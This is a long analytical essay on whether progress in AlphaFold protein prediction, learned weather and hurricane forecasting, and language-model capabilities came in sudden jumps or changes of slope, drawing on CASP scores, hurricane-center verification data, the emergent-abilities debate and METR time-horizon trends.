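Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting switched to learned methods later, and both have better records of progress than ImageNet, Switchboard or WMT. Biologists have scored blind predictions of protein shapes every two years since 1994, and the US National Hurricane Center has data on storm-track forecast errors for every year since 1989. Protein structure prediction has the strongest candidate for a real jump in any of these fields, although results from the previous contest gave some sign of it. In weather forecasting, learned models were slightly better than physical ones at first, and their lead grew over several years. The step was larger for hurricane tracks.

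### The protein contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a contest that tests how well people and programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers collect sequences whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Research groups then have three weeks to submit predictions. They can't tune their methods on the answers, and each has good reason to enter its best system.

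The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines. The scorers lay the predicted structure over the real one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and average the four percentages:

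GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction puts 30% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8, it scores 60. Above 90, the remaining differences are within the experiments' margins of error, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*.

The same page gives the best overall median score as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which scores stagnated. The hardest targets, in a category called free modelling, have no detectable relative of known structure whose shape could serve as a template. On these, the best team's median was at most about 40 from 2006 to 2016. The leading methods were engineered, and many assembled a structure from short fragments of known ones and ranked the results with a hand-designed energy formula. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues,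 2007) lists modest highlights for the 2006 contest: predictions had improved relative to what the best single template could offer, and automatic servers were catching up with teams of experts.

### What improved before AlphaFold 2

In protein structure prediction, programs got much better at predicting which amino acids touch, while overall scores stayed flat. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. A program can line up the same protein from thousands of species, look for pairs of positions that change together, and guess that they are in contact, and enough correct contacts determine the protein's shape.

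Predicting contacts this way requires many related sequences and a way to separate direct contacts from chains of indirect ones. Better statistical methods helped first. Around 2016, groups began to pass the table of pair scores through convolutional networks, which can recognise typical patterns of contacts much as they do patterns in a photograph. The organisers report that the precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018.

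Predicted structures improved later than predicted contacts. In 2018 DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold, whose network predicted the distances between amino acids and not just which ones touched. A separate procedure then bent the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold's median score on the hard targets was nearly 60. It got 24 of 43 hard domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own) roughly right, and the next best group got 14. Other groups had been working on similar approaches, and the field was already improving faster before AlphaFold took the lead.

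### How big was the 2020 jump?

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced its whole system with AlphaFold 2, which takes a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any similar known structures. One part of the network keeps a table describing the alignment and another describing every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. Another part turns the result into atomic positions. DeepMind trained both parts together, so training could adjust the earlier steps to reduce errors in the final positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hard targets.

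The table converts the gain since 2018 into years of prior progress. The overall score for 2018 is about 66, a rough figure because Guinness World Records reports only that the score rose by more than 10%. The earlier scores on hard targets are also approximate.

| Targets | Earlier trend | Points per year | Gain, 2018–2020 | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1994–2018, 47 to 66 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 31 |
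| All | 2016–2018, 60 to 66 | 3.0 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Hard | 2006–2018, 40 to 59 | 1.6 | 28 | 16 |
| Hard | 2016–2018, 40 to 59 | 9.5 | 28 | 1 |

Measured against the long trends, the jump easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year standard. If the overall score in 2018 was 70 instead of 66, the first row falls to 21 years, which is still large. The result is very different in the last row, because someone who expected scores to keep rising as fast as they did from 2016 to 2018 would have predicted about 78 on the hard targets in 2020, only nine points too low.

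Few people would have been that confident after one good contest, and under AI Impacts' rule, the old trend stands until there are two surprising results in a row. So the long trends are the better guide to how surprising the 2020 result was. But the 2018 result should have made a careful observer less sure of them, and a forecast between the two trends would have been reasonable.

AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups is further evidence of a jump. The assessors rank groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for its target. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0 across the targets, against 90.8 for the next best group. This lead can't be converted into years of progress, but it rules out easy targets as the explanation for the 2020 result. The rivals had also improved a lot since 2018, so the field as a whole was improving faster.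 Blopig, the blog of an Oxford protein research group, reproduces a chart from the 2020 meeting in which the organisers plotted separate curves for AlphaFold 2 and for the best predictions without it.

None of the earlier cases combines these features. AlphaFold 2 beat the best prior system, which Microsoft's speech network did not. The trend before it was much longer than the one before AlexNet, and its rivals had entered a contest they wanted to win. The main reservation is that DeepMind had a large full-time team and used a cluster equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 graphics cards for a few weeks, which was more than most university groups could easily afford. But university groups caught up quickly once they knew what to aim for. In July 2021, a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which borrowed ideas from DeepMind's talk at the contest and came close to AlphaFold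 2's accuracy.

As with AlexNet, the jump presumably came from many smaller improvements that outsiders did not see, this time over two years.

### After 2020

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and did not enter the 2022 contest, but many of the groups that did built on it. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports a mean score of 73 for AlphaFold 2 with its default settings, ahead of 61.6 for ESMFold, a network that needs no alignment. The 73 does not show a decline from 92.4, because the targets were different and 73 is a mean while 92.4 is a median. Predicting single domains had become less of a problem than predicting how the domains of a large protein fit together.

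Progress moved to harder problems. For complexes of several proteins, the organisers' score for predicting the surfaces where the proteins touch almost doubled between 2020 and 2022, largely thanks to modified versions of AlphaFold. For RNA molecules, which have far fewer known structures, the best groups in 2022 still relied on expert judgment and older methods. The 2020 jump on one well-defined task therefore did not carry over automatically to related ones.

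### A day per decade

Weather forecasting was still improving when learned methods arrived. A physical model starts from an analysis, a complete picture of the current atmosphere that combines new observations with a recent forecast. It divides the air into a three-dimensional grid and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the forecast time. People write approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. An ensemble is a set of model runs from slightly different starting points, used to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

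These engineered models improved steadily for 40 years. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found that the skill of forecasts three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. They credit advances in science, supercomputers and better observations, especially from satellites.

The first learned models of the whole atmosphere could not compete with good physical models. In 2018 two scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (the European centre), whose physical model is widely considered the best, tried one, a neural network, on a grid with cells about 600 kilometres wide. Two models from 2022 used cells about 28 kilometres wide. The next table gives their errors in the height of a pressure level about five kilometres up, a standard test of large-scale weather forecasts.

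| Model | Developer | Error at five days | Compared with the physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, early 2022 | Nvidia and partners | 463 | 39% higher |
| European centre's physical model | | 334 | |
| Pangu-Weather, late 2022 | Huawei | 297 | 11% lower |

The physical model's error more than doubled between the third day and the fifth, from 153 to 334. At that rate of growth, an 11% lower error equals about seven hours of lead time, or three years of progress if forecasts gain a day of lead time per decade. The learned models improved much faster, cutting their error by 36% in less than a year, but most of that reduction only brought them level with the physical model.

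DeepMind's GraphCast followed weeks later and beat the European centre's main single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. This comparison somewhat favours GraphCast. It was trained to minimise average squared error, which is lower for blurred forecasts when the weather is uncertain, while a single physical forecast includes sharp details that may be in the wrong place. An ensemble is a fairer benchmark, and in 2024 another DeepMind model, GenCast, produced ensembles that beat the European centre's on 97% of 1,320 combinations. The European centre began running its own learned model alongside the physical one in February 2025.

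Global weather forecasting therefore appears to have started improving faster, without a sudden jump. Learned models were behind physics-based models in early 2022, were slightly ahead by the end of the year, and then took the lead in more kinds of forecast. More than two years passed between their first narrow wins and routine use.

### Hurricane tracks

Early learned methods for hurricanes tended to predict one aspect of a storm. *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025) lists separate networks for predicting where storms form, where they go, how strong they get and how much rain they bring. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts a storm's path, strength and size together. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied an article in *Nature*, reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day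 forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. It describes this gain as roughly a decade of progress.

The 2025 season tested DeepMind's model on storms that happened after it was built. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, scored the main models on the same sets of Atlantic forecasts. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

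| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Hurricane center's official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Corrected combination of models (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European centre's physical model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |

The claim holds almost exactly against the European centre's physical model, which had an error of 65.2 miles at two days, compared with 66.5 miles for DeepMind's model at three days. But the European model was not the best available forecast. DeepMind's three-day forecast was as good as the combined forecast at two and a half days, a gain of 12 hours, and its gain over the official forecast was about nine hours. At five days, DeepMind had no advantage over either.

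DeepMind's model probably improved the official forecast it is being compared with, because forecasters at the hurricane center could consult the model in 2025, the first season in which they used such systems. The sample is also small, with 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five, many of them for the same few storms. DeepMind's model did better in the eastern Pacific, where its error at five days was 87.3 miles, against 111.9 for the official forecast and 136.1 for the European model.

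Two of the report's writers, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote DeepMind's article. The score still leaves little room for bias, because it is just the forecast's distance from the storm's final recorded path, and the hurricane center calculates it the same way for every model.

### Turning a day of warning into years

National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* shows how long a day of lead time used to take.

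| Period | Official error at 2 days | Official error at 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 164.2 | 245.5 |
| 2000–09 | 112.6 | 167.2 |
| 2010–19 | 70.2 | 103.4 |
| 2020–24 | 58.7 | 89.8 |

Three-day forecasts in the 2000s were about as good as two-day forecasts in the 1990s, which matches DeepMind's figure of a decade for each extra day of lead time. Progress has since slowed. The three-day error in 2020–24 was about the same as the two-day error in 2007 or 2008, so gaining the latest day of lead time took around 14 years.

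Errors can also be converted directly into years of progress. The three-day error fell by about 3.6% a year from the 1990s to 2020–24, but by only 1.9% a year from the 2010s to 2020–24. The forecasts in the next table all come from the same season, so there are no expected years of progress to subtract.

| DeepMind compared with | Reduction in three-day error | Years at the long-run pace | Years at the recent pace |
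|---|---|---|---|
| European centre's physical model | 35% | 12 | 23 |
| Corrected combination of models | 24% | 7 | 15 |
| Official forecast | 18% | 6 | 11 |

The combination of models is probably the fairest baseline, since it was among the best tools before DeepMind's model arrived. Against that baseline, the jump is 7 to 15 years for three-day forecasts, and there is none for five-day forecasts. This is a borderline case by AI Impacts' standard. DeepMind's "decade" is a reasonable summary, but the choice of baseline changes the size of the jump by a factor of two.

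The hurricane center's yearly averages would not have revealed the switch. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, report that official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, before DeepMind's model was in use. The three-day error fell from 111.0 miles in 2023 to 66.9 miles in 2024, almost the same as DeepMind's in 2025. Storms are much easier to predict in some seasons than in others, so only comparisons on the same storms can isolate the effect of a new method.

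DeepMind's lead over the official forecast grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Official five-day errors in the Atlantic have fallen by about 2.5% a year since the early 2000s, and at that rate a 30% reduction would take about 14 years. The verification data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center and another co-author of DeepMind's article. If the full season confirms these results, the weakness at five days in 2025 was either temporary or partly bad luck.

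### Storm strength

The gain is much less clear for a storm's strength. In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average error in wind speed was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. This was 23% below the error of HWRF, the American hurricane model used for comparison in DeepMind's chart of yearly errors, but only 10% below that of the best newer American hurricane model. HWRF is thus a mild example of the weak baselines found in other fields. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's error was 12.9 knots, worse than the best newer model's 12.0 and the official forecast's 10.5.

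Other learned models were far worse at forecasting strength. According to Lowry, the European centre's learned model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that such models persistently tend to underestimate strong storms. Their correction cut the error by a factor of three when the European centre tested it on the 2025 season. DeepMind had dealt with the problem during training by adding records of nearly 5,000 past storms to the global weather data.

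### What the learned systems inherited

Unlike physical models, learned weather models find patterns in historical records (Michigan Public, 2025), but a physical model produced much of that data. GraphCast and its rivals trained mainly on ERA5, which the European centre made by using its forecasting model to combine decades of observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere, including places without measurements. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis made this way. Forecasts inherit any biases in that analysis, according to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, which describes DeepMind's newest global model. This model also uses satellite and weather-station data directly, which reduces its dependence on the analysis but may not end it. Google added the model to Search and Maps in September 2026 (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate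 global weather AI model*, 2026).

The learned models therefore replaced the step that calculates how the atmosphere changes over time, but still took their starting conditions from the engineered system. Microsoft's 2011 speech recognizer was a similar hybrid, since a GMM-HMM had produced its training targets. The weather models' dependence on the engineered system makes the conversion of their lead into years harder to interpret. The old trend of a day per decade included better observations and better analyses, and the learned models already benefited from all of those improvements. Their lead measures what they add to the engineered system, rather than the difference between two independent ways of forecasting.

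Scoring global forecasts against analyses may also favour models trained on similar analyses. Hurricane track forecasts mostly avoid this problem because the hurricane center scores them against its own reconstruction of each storm's path.

AlphaFold 2 depended less on the methods it beat. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and placed in a public database. It also used engineered programs to find and align related sequences, but its rivals used the same kind of programs and had access to the same structures, so the contest was fair in that respect. The growth of shared data helps explain when the jump came. Public collections of protein sequences had grown enormously by 2020, and a method that looks for positions that change together needs as many related sequences as possible.

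## Why can steady improvement look sudden on a chart of records?

A record curve shows only the best result so far at each date, so it leaves out methods that are improving but haven't yet set a record. Learned weather models' errors fell 36% in 2022, but a record curve would show a fall of 11%, because the physical model held the record until late that year. Leaving out the earlier improvement can make a switch look more sudden than it was, although it can't produce a jump on its own.

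### When one method overtakes another

Suppose an engineered method has an error rate of 30% that falls by one percentage point a year, while a learned method has an error rate of 40% that falls by five points a year.

| Error, % | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered method | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Learned method | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
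| Record | 30 | 29 | 28 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The methods cross after two and a half years, when both have an error of 27.5%. The record falls by one point a year before the crossing and five points a year after it, with no jump in between. The same is true of any two methods that improve continuously, because the lower of two errors a and b is

min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2

If a and b have no jumps, neither does the right-hand side. Real methods improve in small steps, so the record can jump at a crossing, but by no more than the size of one step. A crossing therefore changes the record's slope.

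Anyone who plotted the learned method's own scores could have forecast the crossing by dividing the gap by the difference in yearly improvement, 10 / (5 − 1) = 2.5 years. In translation, Sennrich's chart shows the 2015 neural score below both statistical scores, so a chart of records would have left it out. But many methods trail the record and never catch up, so a forecaster has to decide which ones to take seriously.

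Infrequent measurement is enough to make steady improvement look like a jump. If the invented field held contests only in years 0, 2 and 4, the winning errors would be 30%, 28% and 20%. At the old rate of 1 point a year, the final 8-point drop would have taken 8 years instead of 2, so the last result would be 6 years ahead of the old trend. Yearly contests would reach the same 20% in year 4, but they would give some warning, because the 25% in year 3 would already be two years ahead.

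A one-time increase in data or computing can also make steady improvement look sudden. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, a phrase-based system had the best BLEU score with the least training text, 16.4, and a neural system had the best score with the most, 31.1. If a field had gone straight from the smallest collection to the largest, its record would have jumped 14.7 points just as neural translation took the lead. But the phrase-based system scored 28.4 with the largest collection, so the added data would account for 12.0 of those points and the change of method for only 2.7.

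Laboratories can also create a jump by releasing several improvements together. A team that finds four improvements worth two points each adds four small steps to the chart if it publishes each one as it finds it, or one eight-point jump if it saves them for a yearly contest. AlexNet's refinements reached the public in a single contest entry.

### When researchers leave the old method

Suppose two methods both have an error of 30%, and the old method's error falls by two percentage points a year while the new one's falls by four. If work on both continues, their errors after three years are 24% and 18%, a gap of six points. If everyone abandons the old method at the start, its error stays at 30% and the gap is 12 points. Half of that gap exists because work on the old method stopped. The gap grows further if the people who leave the old method help the new one improve faster.

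This happened in translation. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017) says that the focus of research had "firmly moved" to neural translation. The team still entered phrase-based systems, but these were very similar to the previous year's. In four translation directions involving Turkish or Finnish, the 2017 versions scored within a quarter of a point of the 2016 versions on the same test. Meanwhile, *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that deeper networks, new kinds of ensemble and new ways to use untranslated text together raised scores by 2.2 to 5 points over the team's own baselines. In that year's contest, the JHU team's phrase-based systems were 3.2 to 8.3 points behind the best neural ones.

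A flat line after 2016 is therefore poor evidence that phrase-based translation had reached its limit. The years before the switch are more informative, because most researchers were still working on the method, so their leaving can't explain a plateau that began then. Phrase-based scores for English to German rose by only half a point from 2013 to 2015, which suggests the method was near its limit, at least for that language pair. On ImageNet, the best engineered entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, and AlexNet had not yet drawn researchers away from engineered methods.

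Experiments can also show that an old method was not at its limit, if it still improves with more data, computing or skilled attention. Koehn and Knowles's phrase-based system rose from 24.7 to 28.4 as its training text grew from 24 million words to 386 million, or about 0.9 points per doubling. The neural system gained about 1.4 per doubling over the same range. The phrase-based method had therefore not hit a hard limit, but each further point required roughly twice as much text. In film recommendation, careful tuning of an old baseline matched five years of newer methods, so that plateau was clearly due to neglect. A more general test would compare progress per researcher, or per hour of computing, before and after the switch.

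### When a score gives no partial credit

Suppose a task has ten steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps right | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Whole tasks right | 10.7% | 19.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

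Each five-point gain in the per-step score raises the whole-task score by more than the one before, first by 9 points, then 15, then 25. If the four results came a year apart, the fourth would be about a year ahead of the trend in whole-task scores but exactly on the trend in per-step scores.

Progress is almost invisible when accuracy per step is low. If it rises from 50% to 60%, the share of ten-step tasks completed correctly goes from 0.1% to 0.6%. On a test with 100 such tasks, the better system would probably still score zero.

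This effect explains little about the earlier switches. Word error rate counts each word separately, and an ImageNet entry makes one judgment per photograph. BLEU is steeper because a single wrong word makes every longer sequence containing it wrong too. If a share q of the words is right and errors are independent, the shares of matching one- to four-word sequences are q, q², q³ and q⁴, and BLEU is 100 × q^2.5. Converting the English-German scores to q reduces the 2016 jump from neural translation only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0 years of prior progress.

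### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scoring matters much more in the debate about large language models, networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its charts have training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. But developers move to larger models in big steps, so an ability that appears suddenly as models grow can easily appear suddenly over time too.

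Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that appeared only in larger language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later passed without the changes they had suggested.

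Wei and colleagues had already considered all-or-nothing scoring as one possible explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models were improving in cross-entropy loss while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. This loss is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. But they thought a lack of partial credit was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer.

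Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a stronger case for the scoring explanation. They started from the same arithmetic as the ten-step example. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly that number to the power L. They then tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

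Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two measures, exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues could also create apparent emergence by changing the measure. A family of convolutional networks improved smoothly on MNIST digits, but seemed to jump when a point required getting five digits right in a row.

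These results are convincing for arithmetic, where the researchers could rescore the models' answers, but less so for models whose outputs were private. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some emergent abilities may be real.

### Do any jumps survive continuous scoring?

Some jumps appear to remain under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as examples. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85 / 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent under their threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

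In the most direct experiment, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared each model's loss on general text with its performance on 12 tests. On eight tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. But performance climbed gradually after that point, so this is better evidence for a change of slope than for a jump.

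Continuous scoring doesn't always make progress predictable, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they calculated the probability among only the listed answers, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to 40%, and the Brier score, which is also continuous, did not restore it. The share fell because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model's probability for the right answer doubles from 10% to 20%, but its probability for a wrong one rises from 5% to 30%, the model goes from right to wrong.

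Chance can also make smooth progress look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random starting points for each size. At many sizes, some runs learned to add longer numbers than they had trained on and others failed, with few in between. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%, but a developer who trains one model of each size is most likely to see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%.

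The split between success and failure remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so scoring doesn't explain it. They also found a real threshold, since successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Their language-model experiments showed similar splits on MMLU, but they retrained those models after resetting the last layers, because training dozens of large models from scratch would have cost too much. Nobody knows how often training runs of the largest models would split this way.

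*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. These measures describe the text a small model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about useful abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The way tasks were scored probably explains many of the original examples of sudden jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all.

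### When users need the whole task

A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter. Someone who needs all ten steps done has little use for a system that usually gets eight right. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the share of finished ten-step tasks from 60% to 90%. A company that needs nine tasks in ten completed would start using the system at about that point, after years of steady progress that had made no difference to its work. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgments of quality have similar thresholds.

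The same applies to dangerous abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that an ability can appear suddenly even if the mechanism behind it develops gradually. If a little more training can make a dangerous ability appear, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Scoring each step of a task separately could give earlier warning, but only if testers know which steps the task requires and how often the model can recover from a mistake.

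## Has AI progress since 2019 come in jumps or in changes of slope?

The leading general-purpose AI systems since 2019 have been large language models, so switches since then have replaced one learned method with another. The largest began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The broadest measures of AI ability suggest that progress became nearly twice as fast in 2024, some months before reasoning models arrived. Single models have mostly been only months ahead of the trend. The best candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026.

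### Two broad measures

Single benchmarks are a poor guide to these years, because new models often reach the top of the scale within a year or two. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, therefore measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve:

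p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The model usually finishes them much faster, so it doesn't work alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

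The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks instead. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon uses a curve of the same shape but with the logarithm of human time as D, while Ho and colleagues estimate D from the scores. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores link the two, so a 2023 model tested only on the easy one can be placed on the same scale as a 2025 model tested only on the hard one.

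On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with α = 1, a year of such progress raises a score of 50% to 63%, and on one with α = 4 it raises it to 90%. (Epoch's published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.) Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts the time horizon fairly well:

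h = e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes

By this formula, 0.55 units multiply the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

### Faster progress from 2024

METR first reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
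|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2023 with either set of tasks, but how much faster depends on the set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. (METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row rely on the old tasks for those years.)

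The next table gives the horizons of some leading models. The figures up to November 2025 come from METR. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article about METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
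|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
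| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | |

The time horizon hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew twelvefold in nine months. Part of that growth probably comes from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and leading models passed through that easier range in 2024.

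The acceleration remains if we look only at longer tasks, where the scale is more even. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, much faster than the long-run average of 196 days. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people also affect the trend less than they affect single models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, including people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

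Epoch's method gives a similar result without using data on how long tasks take humans. Ho and colleagues searched their data for a break and found one in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. By their formula, the doubling time of the horizon fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

That is an acceleration of 1.95 times, just below the factor of two they required to declare a detection. In simulations, their method also gave false alarms at rates between 14% and 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Noise had the largest effect on the speed of detection. Making it eight times larger made detection about four times slower, while an eightfold acceleration was no easier to detect than a twofold one. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports false-alarm rates of only 5% to 15% for a different detector, which looks for rising acceleration,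 but tests it only on simulated data. The 2024 break is more believable because it also appears in results on METR's tasks, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

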